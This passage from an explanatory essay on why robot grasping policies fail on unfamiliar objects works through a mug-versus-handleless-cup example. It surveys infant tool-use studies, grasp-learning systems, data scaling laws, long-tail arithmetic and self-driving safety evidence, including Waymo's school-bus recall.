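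However, much younger children can keep using a familiar grip even when it doesn't work. Barrett, Davis and Needham (2007), in *Learning About Tools in Infancy*, gave 28 infants aged 12 to 18 months a box that lit up inside when they pushed a tool through a hole. On the hard trials, only the tool's thin end would fit, so the infants had to hold it by the other end, which on a spoon is the bowl. The experimenter showed them how twice before each attempt. The infants succeeded in 57% of trials with an unfamiliar tool of a similar shape, but in only 22% with the spoon. Most of them took the spoon by its handle and tried to push the bowl into the hole, sometimes up to five times in one trial. When the hole was wide enough for either end, they succeeded in 78% of trials with the spoon, so the task itself wasn't too hard.

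This is the closest human parallel to the robot that always grasps the handle, and the infants had even seen someone demonstrate the right grip. Spoons may also be awkward to hold by the bowl, which could explain part of the difference. In a later student thesis, *Mismatched Tool*, infants did worse with a new tool if it had a metal bowl like a spoon's, so a superficial resemblance may be enough to make infants use the old grip.

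A Macmillan textbook describes the infants' behaviour as functional fixedness, but their problem may be different from the one Duncker studied. The adults he tested had a fixed idea of what a box was for, while the infants seem to have had a habit of holding a particular end. The infants' habit is more relevant to the cup example, because the robot's policy doesn't represent what a mug is for.

### Do people really learn from narrow data?

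The comparison between the person and the robot can look unfair because the person has had far more practice. The mug-grasping policy learned from 300 grasps. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 13,000 waking hours by the age of three. At ten grasps an hour, that would be about 130,000 grasps of toys, food, shoes and spoons, including failures. Humans have also evolved hands that can wrap around things and skin that can feel them slip.

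In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues made the best-known case for a deeper difference between how people and machines learn. In one of their examples, a DeepMind program had practised the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours, while the people it was compared with had played for about two. They argued that people learn fast because they build models of what causes what, and because even infants have some grasp of how objects behave. They accepted that the human players had a lifetime of other experience, and argued that machines would need an equivalent.

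In a published reply, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind accepted most of the list of ingredients but wanted machines to learn them from experience, with less built in by designers. The Frostbite comparison is out of date. By 2021 a program called EfficientZero could match typical human scores across a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, without any earlier experience of the world. The number of hours a machine needed to play was therefore a poor measure of what machines lacked in principle.

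The objection is right about the cup, because an adult who lifts a handleless one has not generalised from mugs alone. The adult's success mostly shows what broad experience can do, and doesn't show that a better learner could succeed with only the robot's recordings. Barrett and colleagues ran a fairer test in their second experiment, which gave people narrow practice with something new.

Thirty-six infants spent a week at home with the unfamiliar tool, using it to push pom-poms out of a tube for about five minutes a day. One group practised holding the round end, another the straight end, and a third alternated. Afterwards the infants tried two new tasks. The light box required holding the round end, and pulling a post around a track required holding the straight end.

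| Grip practised for a week | Success when the task needed the round end held | Success when the task needed the straight end held |
|---|---|---|
| Round end | 96% | 21% |
| Straight end | 33% | 67% |

Practice with one grip helped when the new task needed that grip, but the infants who had practised only with the round end did worse on the track than infants with no practice. All three practice groups had used the tool for pushing, so the infants carried over which end to hold. Those who alternated did better than the unpractised infants on the light box and about as well on the track. Each group had only 12 infants, but the result suggests that people, too, can learn a narrow habit from narrow practice, and that practising both grips can prevent it.

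## Can a robot be designed to grasp mugs it has not seen?

A robot could practise more grips, as some of the infants did. But designers can also build in facts about grasping that hold for every mug, so the robot doesn't have to learn them from data. One such fact is that when a mug is turned or moved, the right grasp turns or moves with it, as in RageVLA's rearranged demonstrations.

When a mug is turned or moved, the grasp should turn or move with it. A policy that starts from pixels has to learn this rule from examples. If a handle can point in 36 directions and the mug can stand in 100 places, a single mug has 3,600 arrangements. A robot with the rule built in can treat them all as one, so its training only has to cover the differences between mugs. Roboticists call this property equivariance, which means that the output turns or moves in the same way as the input.

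### Finding the same spot on another mug

To grasp a new mug where a person grasped an old one, a robot must find the corresponding spot on the new mug. Florence, Manuelli and Tedrake (2018), in *Dense Object Nets*, trained a network to give every pixel of an object a descriptor, a short list of numbers that identifies a point on the object. A robot arm moved a depth camera around an object for about 70 seconds, and software combined the images into a 3D model. The model shows which pixels in two images are the same physical point, so nobody has to label them. Training pulls the descriptors of matching pixels together. Pixels that don't match incur a penalty of (M − D)² if the distance D between their descriptors is less than a chosen margin M. With M = 0.5, a distance of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.09, and a distance of 0.6 gives none.

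A person can then click on one point in one picture, and the robot finds the closest descriptor in a new scene and grasps there. After training on only four shoes, the robot could grasp the chosen point on shoes it had not seen. Descriptors also matched across different hats and different mugs. Florence and colleagues demonstrated the grasping but gave no success rates. They also found that, with some plain objects, the network could learn which side was nearest the table instead of the object's parts. They prevented this by randomly changing the backgrounds and rotating the images.

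A year later, in *kPAM*, Manuelli, Gao and colleagues (2019) used just a few points, called keypoints, which a person chose. For mugs, these were the centres of the top, the bottom and the handle. A network learned to locate them, and a program then calculated how to move the mug to put them in the right places, such as the centre of the handle on the peg of a rack. After the network had trained on 21 mugs, the robot hung 25 new mugs of normal size five times each without failing. It succeeded only half the time with five very small mugs, whose handles were less than 2 cm high or wide.

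Manuelli and colleagues point out that every keypoint must exist on every object the robot may encounter. A cup without a handle has no handle centre, but standing a mug upright on a shelf requires only the top and bottom points, which every cup has. So how far such a system generalises depends partly on which points its designer chose for the task.

### Carrying a grasp over to a new shape

In *Neural Descriptor Fields*, Simeonov, Du and colleagues (2021) gave descriptors to points in the space around an object as well as on its surface. They trained a network to reconstruct shapes from partial 3D scans by predicting whether any given point is inside or outside the object. To do this well, the network has to encode where the point lies relative to the rim, the handle and other parts, so its internal numbers for that point can serve as the descriptor.

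The system represents the gripper as a cloud of points. When a person demonstrates a grasp, it records the descriptor of each point. For a new mug, it starts with the gripper in a random position and adjusts it until the descriptors match the recorded ones as closely as possible. If the demonstration was at the rim, the match is at the rim of the new mug, even if that mug is taller. The network is also equivariant by design. It measures every position from the centre of the scan, so sliding the mug does not change these measurements, and its layers rotate their output when the scan rotates.

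The robot was given ten demonstrations of taking an upright mug by the rim and hanging it up by its handle. In simulation, it then grasped 96% of new upright mugs and completed the whole task with 88%. With mugs lying at any angle, which the demonstrations had not included, it grasped 78% and completed the task with 58%. A system based on Dense Object Nets completed the task with 45% of the upright mugs and 17% of those at any angle. The guarantee that the robot's grasp will turn with the mug is exact only for a complete scan, and when a mug is on its side, the cameras see parts that were hidden before, such as the bottom. The robot also relied on much more training than the ten demonstrations, since its network had already learned shapes from 100,000 computer-generated scenes of mugs, bowls and bottles.

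This method would probably do better with a handleless cup if the demonstrated grasps were at the rim, because the cup's rim is much like a mug's. If they were at the handle, the search would still return its best match, which might be an empty spot beside the cup. This is an inference from the method, because Simeonov and colleagues used mugs that could hang by their handles. According to MIT News' *An easier way to teach robots new skills*, the system works only for the category it trained on, so a robot taught with mugs couldn't pick up headphones. The rims of cups, bowls and mugs look much the same up close, and a follow-up, *Local Neural Descriptor Fields* (2023), aims to carry grasps over to other kinds of object by describing only the shape close to each point.

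### AnyMug turns every handle to the left

A robot using Neural Descriptor Fields chooses a grasp and then carries it out. AnyMug, the mug-grasping system from June 2026, takes a new observation 12 times a second and can correct its approach. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* describes how AnyMug applies the same rotation to the policy's observations and actions.

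A camera above the table takes a depth image. The program estimates the centres of the mug and its handle, and works out the direction from one to the other. It then shifts and turns the image so that the mug is in the middle and the handle points left. The policy outputs a movement for this adjusted image, and the program rotates the movement back to match the mug's actual orientation before the arm carries it out.

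Suppose the handle points towards the top of the image. The program rotates the image a quarter turn anticlockwise, so the handle points left. If the policy then outputs "move 1 cm left", the program rotates that movement a quarter turn clockwise, and the gripper moves 1 cm towards the top of the original image, where the handle is. AnyMug's movements are therefore tied to the handle's direction before training begins, whereas the toy policy with one adjustable number had to learn to move in that direction.

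The policy still has to learn how to line up the fingers with handles of different shapes and when to close the gripper. It learns by trial and error in simulation, using 30 mugs that stand upright or upside down. Because it doesn't learn from demonstrations, it has no conflicting routes to average. It earns a reward for bringing the gripper close to the handle, turning the gripper to a suitable angle and having a finger on each side of the handle, and loses some reward for large movements.

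The program scores the fingers by drawing an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the handle towards each fingertip. If the arrows are u and v, the score is −u·v, which is minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the fingers are on opposite sides of the handle, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are on the same side. The program multiplies this score by a factor that shrinks with distance, so the policy gets little reward for holding the fingers apart far from the handle. When the researchers removed this part of the reward, the gripper closed on nothing in every trial.

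### How well AnyMug works, and why

The researchers compared AnyMug with other systems on mugs that were not in its training set. One of these systems estimates where the mug is and moves to a pre-planned grasp without correcting itself on the way. Its results in simulation depend on how much error the researchers added to the grasp position, so the table gives a range of results for typical errors of 2 cm to 3 cm.

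| System | Upright, simulated | Upside down, simulated | Upright, real | Upside down, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyMug | 93% | 94% | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Grasp planned in advance | 90% to 63% | 86% to 59% | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 36% | 34% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The real-world test used only five mugs, each tried twice in each of two orientations. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%. AnyMug's lead over the diffusion policy, 16 successes to 3, is too large to be luck. It beat the planned grasp by only three successes in 20 trials, which is weak evidence that correcting the approach helps on a real robot.

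The gap between 93% and 36% also overstates the effect of the rotation, because the diffusion policy worked from the original image and imitated demonstrations, while AnyMug had an estimate of the handle's position and a reward designed for handles. A fairer comparison is with AnyMug without the shared frame, which succeeded with 32% of upright mugs and 41% of upside-down ones. Results varied a good deal between training runs, but by far less than this drop.

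The frame works well only if the policy is trained on slightly inaccurate frames. During training, the researchers added errors to the mug's estimated position and angle, typically about 3 mm and 4 to 10 degrees, to match those of a real estimator. Without these errors, success fell to 36% for upright mugs, almost as low as without the frame, and to 69% for upside-down ones. Building in rotation isn't enough by itself either. Of two diffusion policies with rotation built into their networks, one succeeded with about 54% of mugs and the other with fewer than 20%.

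### Why a handleless cup is outside the design

AnyMug would probably fail on a cup without a handle. This is an inference from the method, since every trial required grasping a handle. The program uses the centre of the handle to decide how far to turn the image, and a handleless cup has no such point. If the estimator gave one anyway, the program would turn the image to match a handle that isn't there, and the policy would probably close the gripper on air. More practice under the same reward wouldn't correct this, because the reward depends on getting close to the handle, and lifting a cup firmly by the rim counts as a failure.

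The designers have built in Rule A, "close on the handle", and made it work with far more mugs. That is reasonable for a robot that has to use mugs properly. But the built-in knowledge is about how handles turn and move, so it doesn't help with a mug that has no handle. If a mug's handle were against a wall, the program could still turn the image correctly. But AnyMug was trained on mugs with nothing around them, so its training didn't require the policy to check for room for the fingers. The researchers list clutter, shiny surfaces and mugs lying on their sides as cases they have yet to address.

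Even a mathematical guarantee doesn't remove this kind of limit. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* gives one for its rim-grasping policy. After learning from demonstrations, the policy practises on N further simulated mugs. With 99% confidence, its average failure rate on new mugs is then at most

failure rate in practice + √[(K + ln(200√N)) / 2N],

where K measures how much the practice changed the policy. Suppose the policy fails on 5% of 500 practice mugs and K is 4. The second term is about 0.11, so the guaranteed limit is 16%. With 5,000 mugs and the same K, it would be about 9%. But the formula assumes that the new mugs come from the same distribution as the practice mugs. If every practice mug had a handle, the guarantee wouldn't cover a cup without one, although a policy that takes the rim might well lift it.

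### Planners that accept any firm hold

General grasp planners come much closer to Rule B, which accepts any narrow, strong part. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) trained a network on 6.7 million computer-generated examples to predict from a depth image how likely a grasp is to hold. In a test with 40 household objects it had not seen before, the network rated 69 grasps as reliable, and 68 of them worked.

In *AnyGrasp*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a planner for two-finger grippers on real depth images of only 144 objects. It cleared bins containing more than 300 unfamiliar objects, and 93.3% of its grasps succeeded. People did about as well when they had to use the same kind of gripper and couldn't correct a grasp once they had started it. The planner scores possible grasps across the scene and prefers those close to the object's centre of gravity. It gives a grasp a score of zero if something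 leaves no room for the gripper, a check that is needed when a mug is against a wall.

Much of the difference between AnyGrasp and the robot in the cup example comes from their training data. The robot's demonstrations show only one grip per mug. For AnyGrasp, a program marked grasps all over a 3D model of each object, at places where two fingers would press firmly from opposite sides. With labels like these, a robot can learn about grasping the handle, the rim and the body from a single mug.

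Planners of this kind have probably been good enough since at least 2022 if the only aim is to lift a handleless cup. But Fang and colleagues count any grasp that lifts the object as a success, so a planner isn't penalized for putting a finger in the drink.

### Picking the grip that suits the task

*CAGE* (Liu, Daruna and Chernova, 2019) adds the missing step of ranking the grips that should hold by how well they suit the task. Its system judges each grip by the part of the object the fingers would touch, the object's state and the task, and can learn not to hold a cup of hot tea by its opening. The researchers labelled 20 grips in each of 700 situations as suitable, neutral or unsuitable, for a total of 14,000 labels.

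One part of the network learns general rules, such as not holding a container by its opening when pouring. Another part memorises particular combinations, which allows for exceptions, such as holding an empty cup by its opening to hand it over. The full system scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 means that every suitable grip ranks above all the others. The score fell to 0.80 without information about the object's state and to 0.73 without information about the task.

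Liu and colleagues tested a real robot in 32 situations that they had kept out of training. In 16 of them the task made sense, and the robot chose a suitable grip every time and lifted the object in 15. The other 16 involved tasks that made no sense, such as hammering with a ceramic bowl, and the robot correctly refused them all. However, a person had to tell the system what the task was and whether the cup was hot or full, and the training set had only 44 objects, of five kinds.

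Choosing between the rim and the handle requires both abilities. Suppose a gripper is too narrow to go around the body of a cup.

| Situation | Grips that would hold | Grips that suit the task | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug of hot tea standing free, to be carried | Handle or rim | Handle or body | Handle |
| The same mug with its handle against a wall | Rim | Handle or body | None as it stands |
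| Empty cup without a handle, to be put away | Rim | Rim or body | Rim |

A planner alone might pick up a mug of hot tea by the rim, while a system that considered only the task might reach for the handle even when it is against a wall and there is no room for a finger.

In the case in the middle row, the robot could move the mug before grasping it. Pavlichenko and Behnke (2023), in *Dexterous Pre-grasp Manipulation for Human-like Functional Categorical Grasping*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand to push and turn an object until it could take hold of it properly. After less than three hours of training on a single graphics processor, one policy could do this with new mugs, drills and spray bottles. They didn't test it on a real hand, and each object was alone on the table, so a mug against a wall would still be a new problem.

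A wider gripper would also change the middle row, because it could take the mug by the body. In *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026) applied Gibson's idea of affordances by giving a network 21 numbers that describe the robot, including how far its gripper opens. They started with parts that people had marked as graspable. A simulated arm then tried five approaches to each point, and the point kept its label only if at least one of them worked. The network was better at predicting which parts a given gripper could hold than one without the 21 numbers.

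### Functional grasps beyond mugs

Recent systems try to find grasps that are both firm and suited to the task, for many kinds of object. *GraspMolmo* (Deshpande, 2025) took a model that had already learned from pictures and text and trained it further on 379,000 computer-generated examples. When asked to pour tea, the trained model selects a grasp on the teapot's handle instead of its body. On complex real-world tasks, it predicted a suitable grasp 70% of the time, compared with 35% for the next best system.

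Other projects use hands with several fingers, which can hold a tool much as a person does. *Generate, Transfer, Adapt* (2026) starts from a single human demonstration and creates many varied objects on which to repeat the grasp. Its dataset has 100 objects in each of nine categories, including drills, staplers and spray bottles, and took about three days to generate on 48 processors. Objects within a category differ in shape and appearance but work in the same way, so the dataset provides many new handles and triggers but isn't designed to teach a robot what to do when the usual part is missing.

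*FunGrasp-Zero* (2026) achieved the highest recent score, in a simulated test of grasping unfamiliar objects in the way their use requires. It succeeded 92% of the time with the robot hands used in training and 86% with new hands. An earlier method's success rate fell from 76% to 43% when the hand changed, so what a policy learns about using objects can be closely tied to one hand.

The training data in *OpenDexGrasp* (2026) fit the cup example best. A program first generated 1.24 million grasps for objects in 105 categories, and a model that reads images and text judged that about 45% of them would let the hand use the object. The rest were meant only to hold it. The system then trained on a smaller set of about 27,000 grasps, which came from people steering a robot hand and from software that transferred their grasps to matching points on similar objects, much as Dense Object Nets did with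 shoes. *OpenDexGrasp* tests functional grasps and stable ones separately, on both familiar and unfamiliar categories. A robot needs both kinds for a cup without a handle, because the usual functional grasp isn't available and the robot must find another that will hold.

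## How much more data do rare cases need?

A robot that can turn its grasp to match a turned mug still has to learn from data how cups differ. Its designers can record more objects, more rooms, or more repeats with the same objects and rooms. Repeats are the easiest to collect, but after a while they help the least.

### Objects, rooms and repeats

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) compared the three on a real robot. People used a hand-held gripper to record more than 40,000 demonstrations, mainly of pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its mat. The robot then made more than 15,000 test attempts.

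To test how the number of training objects affects performance, the researchers made 120 recordings with each of 32 objects in one room. They trained policies on 1 to 32 of these objects, using anywhere from a small fraction to all of the recordings, and tested each policy on eight new objects. Testers gave points for each step of the task, scaled so that a perfect attempt scored 1. With 8 training objects, the policies scored above 0.8 on both tasks, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. A similar experiment with one object in up to 32 rooms also showed steady gains, but the first few extra rooms helped less than the first few extra objects had.

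When each object had its own room, extra demonstrations stopped improving scores after about 50 per pair of room and object, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Lin and colleagues then tried 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. Across all four tasks, the robot succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in eight unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects.

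Giving every object its own room seems to conflict with the warning from Xing and colleagues about recording each mug on its own tablecloth. The cases probably differ because the task stayed the same in the separate rooms and the object's position varied. A policy could use the room to identify the bottle, but it would still have to locate the bottle visually to reach for it.

The scores roughly follow a power law. If X is the number of training pairs, the gap between the score and a perfect 1 is about β × X^(−a), where β and a are constants fitted to the results. For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that the robot would need 1,191 pairs to score 0.99. It scored about 0.93 with 32 pairs, so shrinking the gap nearly sevenfold would take 37 times as many pairs. This puts the exponent a slightly above 0.5, so halving the gap takes nearly four times as many pairs. Lin and colleagues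 did not test the prediction, and they fitted each curve to only six points. In a similar experiment with 1 to 16 objects, *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) also found that gains shrank as objects were added, and that a power law fitted only approximately.

Like the guarantee for the rim-grasping policy, the curve covers only new objects of the same kind as those in training, so a curve fitted to mugs with handles would not apply to cups without them. The results also depended heavily on earlier training. Lin and colleagues started with a network already trained on a large collection of images. When they trained the same network from scratch, its score on the pouring task fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

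### From 3 homes to 104

*π0.5* (2025), the paper that introduced Physical Intelligence's model π₀.₅, reports a larger test of the same idea. The researchers trained versions of the model on household recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They used the same number of training samples for each version, so the differences between versions came from the variety of the data rather than the amount. The robot then had to put dishes in a sink, pack things into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed in mock homes that were not in the training data.

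Performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The researchers also trained a model on recordings from the test homes themselves, and the model trained on 104 other locations did about as well on these tasks. This held only when the training also included data from other robots and the web. Without that data, both models did much worse.

In a second experiment, the robot had to pick up whichever object a person named. Its success rate rose with the number of training locations even for kinds of object that had never appeared in the training data, apparently because each new home added new household items. The rate rose more slowly for these objects than for new examples of familiar kinds. For a robot that has seen only mugs, a handleless cup falls between an unfamiliar kind of object and a new example of a familiar one, so training in more homes would probably help with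 the cup, but less than with another mug.

### Training in simulated scenes

A program can generate a new simulated room in seconds, whereas recording in a new home requires going there. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 150,000 simulated scenes to teach a humanoid robot to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. In each scene, a scripted program performed the task using the bowl's exact position, which it read from the simulator. This produced about 650 hours of recordings with 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The robot's control policy then learned to imitate the program from camera images and the robot's joint positions.

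With 5,000 demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 40% of new simulated scenes, and with 50,000 it succeeded in 67%. Tripling the number to 150,000 brought no further gain. Rayyan and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator, a script that works through fixed phases (reach, descend, close, lift) and keeps track of the current one. The policy has to infer the phase from a single moment. In one example, it closed the gripper near the bowl but too far away to grasp it. More recordings of the same script couldn't fix this because they would also lack the phase information.

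Practice by trial and error, with a reward only for a successful fetch, raised the success rate in simulation from 67% to 83%. The same practice hardly helped the version that had seen only 5,000 demonstrations, because it succeeded too rarely to learn much from its successes. On a real robot in unfamiliar scenes, the final policy fetched the bowl in 22 of 30 trials (73.3%), compared with 17 of 30 before the practice. It had never trained on real-world data, but it had learned to fetch only bowls. A version trained on 350,000 demonstrations with many kinds of object reached 62% in simulation.

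*MolmoB0T* (2026) used simulation on a larger scale, with 1.7 million demonstrations. Without any real-world training on a robot, its main model succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real trials of moving objects on a table, compared with 39.2% for π₀.₅. The data alone doesn't explain this result, because a model with the older π₀ design reached only 46.5% after training on the simulated data.

Other experiments kept the number of recordings fixed and changed only their variety. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) varied the cups, the layout and the background for a robot stacking cups. *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (2026) generated altered versions of the objects' shapes.

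| Experiment | What increased | Number of recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Real2Worlds2Real* | Simulated worlds, from 10 to 1,000 | 1,000 | Success in unseen scenes kept rising |
| *Function-Preserving Data Generation* | Object shapes, from 1 to 225 | 3,000 | Success rose on every task, but levelled off early for simple pick-up |
| *MolmoB0T* | Kinds of object, from 10 to 100 | 50,000 | Success rose in simulation but soon levelled off on a real robot |
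| *MolmoB0T* | Environments | 50,000 | Little effect |

The last row conflicts with Lin and colleagues' advice to record in as many places as possible. Each environment in *MolmoB0T* contained several rooms, so even the smallest set of environments may have been varied enough, and its model had already learned from a great many images. The real-robot tests behind its comparisons also used just 30 trials each, too few to reveal a modest gain. Still, when a robot only has to pick things up, a few dozen object shapes may cover most of what affects the movement, and new wallpaper doesn't change where the fingers should go.

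A cup-lifting robot most needs variety in how to hold things, and simulated datasets differ a good deal in how much they provide. Rayyan and colleagues' script chose at random among the grasps that the robot could reach, so its recordings show the same sort of object held in different places. *SimFoundry* (2026) instead generates variants of an object that keep its affordances, and found that adding them raised success on real robots by 17% on average. Variants of a mug would presumably still have a handle, so the robot might train on thousands of them without ever having a reason to grasp the rim.

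In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied which practice tasks help a robot with tasks it has not practised. They found that the practice tasks had to require a wide range of strategies, and that having many tasks was not enough. For cups, this would mean including some that the robot can lift only by the rim and others only by the body.

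### The arithmetic of unusual cups

Even a varied set of recordings will leave out some kinds of cup, because there is a long tail of unusual kinds that are individually rare but common when taken together. Suppose there are 5,000 unusual types, such as cups with two handles or mugs whose handle has snapped off, and a robot encounters each type once in every 50,000 cups. Together, these types would make up 5,000/50,000, or 10%, of the cups it encounters.

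Each random example has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a particular unusual type, so the chance that n random examples all miss that type is (1 − 1/50,000)^n, which is very close to e^(−n/50,000). With 10,000 examples, this is e^(−0.2), or 0.82, so about 82% of the unusual types are missing from the data. Since unusual types make up 10% of encounters, the robot will face a type it has never seen in 0.82 × 10% = 8.2% of all encounters. With 100,000 examples, the chance of missing a type falls to e^(−2), or 0.135, and the robot will face an unseen type in 1.4% of encounters.

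| Random examples collected | Examples of unusual cups | Unusual types seen, out of 5,000 | Encounters with an unseen type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 9.8% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 906 | 8.2% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 4,323 | 1.4% |
| 250,000 | 25,000 | 4,966 | 0.07% |

Nine-tenths of this effort goes to ordinary cups that the robot could probably lift already. The robot may also need to see each type more than once. If it needed 50 demonstrations of each type, the number Lin and colleagues recommend for each pair of object and room, the average type would reach 50 after 2.5 million random examples.

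In practice, the problem is likely to be worse, because some types are far rarer than others. Suppose that half of the unusual encounters come from 2,500 types as common as before, and the other half from 250,000 types that each occur once in five million encounters. The robot would still face an unseen type in 5.6% of encounters after 100,000 examples, and in 4.1% after a million. The additional 900,000 examples would cover nearly all of the remaining moderately rare types but leave most of the very rare ones unseen.

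A collector can do better by looking for unusual cups on purpose. In the first version of the calculation, if half of the examples were unusual cups instead of a tenth, each unusual type would appear five times as often. After 10,000 examples, the robot would face an unseen type in 3.7% of encounters instead of 8.2%. The collector can do this by picking cups that look odd, without a list of the 5,000 types.

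### Learning parts instead of types

The calculation is much too pessimistic for cups because it assumes that learning to lift one type doesn't help with the others. Suppose the 5,000 types are all the combinations of 10 handle shapes (one of which is no handle), 10 rims, 10 widths and 5 materials. Then there are only 35 separate features to learn about. Each handle shape appears on a tenth of the unusual cups, or in 1% of all encounters, so 1,000 random examples would include about ten of each shape.

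At that point, a robot that learns type by type has seen 99 of the 5,000 types. A robot that learns about each feature separately has almost certainly seen all 35 features, and could in principle work out a grip for any combination. The type-by-type robot would need about a thousand times as much data to see nearly every type even a few times. Rule B lets a robot apply even more of what it learns from one cup to others, because the rule depends only on whether a part is narrow and strong enough to grasp.

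Sharing works only to the extent that the features are separate. A thin rim is a good place to hold a cup unless it's full of hot tea, so a robot that learned about rims and tea separately could still get the combination wrong. Ordinary training also doesn't guarantee that a network will divide cups into useful parts. The diffusion policies that He and colleagues tested didn't even work out an in-between movement for a cup standing between two familiar positions.

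### When a learner has to memorise

If a rare type shares nothing useful with other types, the learner can do little except remember the examples it has. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a theory of why. By his definition, a learner memorises an example's label if it gets the example right after training on it, but probably wouldn't have without it.

The cup calculation shows why this can be necessary. After 10,000 random examples, about 820 unusual types are expected to have appeared exactly once (5,000 × 0.2 × e^(−0.2)). Together they make up about 820/50,000, or 1.6%, of future encounters. A learner that dismissed every one-off example as a fluke would get these wrong, on top of the 8.2% of encounters with types it had never seen. After 100,000 examples, one-off types would make up 2.7% of encounters, twice the share of types still unseen.

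Some one-off examples are flukes, such as mislabelled pictures, and the learner can't distinguish them from real but rare types. Memorising a fluke usually does little harm, because nothing like it comes up again, while forgetting a real type causes a mistake every time that type returns. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far these theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. Feldman's theory also concerns labels, so applying it to a robot's movements is an extrapolation.

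A robot that memorises in this sense can follow a general rule for most cups and remember a few exceptions, as one part of CAGE's network does for particular combinations of object, state and task. This is different from replaying one movement whatever the camera shows, which is what critics suspect of policies trained on LIBERO. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can also combine rare cases it has memorised to handle combinations it has not seen. For example, a robot that remembered one cup without a handle and one very slippery mug might manage a slippery cup without a handle.

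### How recognition rises with frequency

Models also recognise a type better when they have seen it often than when they have seen it once. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) compared how well models trained on images and text recognise a concept with how often that concept appeared in their training data. Each tenfold increase in frequency raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of something adds ten percentage points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about ten more. The models did much worse on concepts that never appeared than on the rest.

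If a model needed 1,000 pictures of an unusual type of cup, collecting them at random would require about 50 million pictures of cups. That many pictures could be gathered online, but people steering a robot could not record anywhere near that many examples. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may need fewer examples. Recognising a cup is also not enough to determine how to hold it, and a robot could grasp many cups well without being able to name them.

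### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Driving is the largest real test of how an AI system handles rare cases. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles a self-driving car would have to drive to show that it is safe. Their reasoning resembles the calculation for unseen cups.

Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A car that was exactly as safe would drive m miles without a fatal crash with probability e^(−m/100 million), which falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. A car therefore has to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

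It takes much longer to show that a car is somewhat safer than human drivers. In 5.4 billion miles, human drivers would have 54 fatal crashes, and a car that was 20% safer would have about 43. That difference is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a test would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on what it was meant to show. They estimated that the test fleets of the time would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, and concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale.

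Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has since nearly reached the lower figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five urban areas. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower. But according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company still doesn't have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. It added about 50 million miles in the latest three months. At that rate, it would need about 26 more years to reach 5.4 billion.

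The human figure is an estimate, since people don't report every crash, and Waymo did the comparison itself. But an independent study by an American institute funded by insurers supports the overall result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. In Austin their overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample there was small.

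### School buses and dark traffic lights

A system can perform well on average and still have a serious fault in one kind of situation. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that overall safety figures can give too little weight to unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

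In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 cases in which Waymo's cars drove past such a bus. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo said the problem had caused no injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include any of the 19 cases.

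Part of the problem was how the cars responded to buses they had recognised. According to the recall document quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had also designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A car could stop for a bus, classify itself as blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way. This would be sensible if the bus were trying to pull out, but it was dangerous when children were crossing. The mistake is more like reaching for the handle of a mug that stands against a wall than failing to grasp a cup with no handle, because the object was familiar but the circumstances called for a different action.

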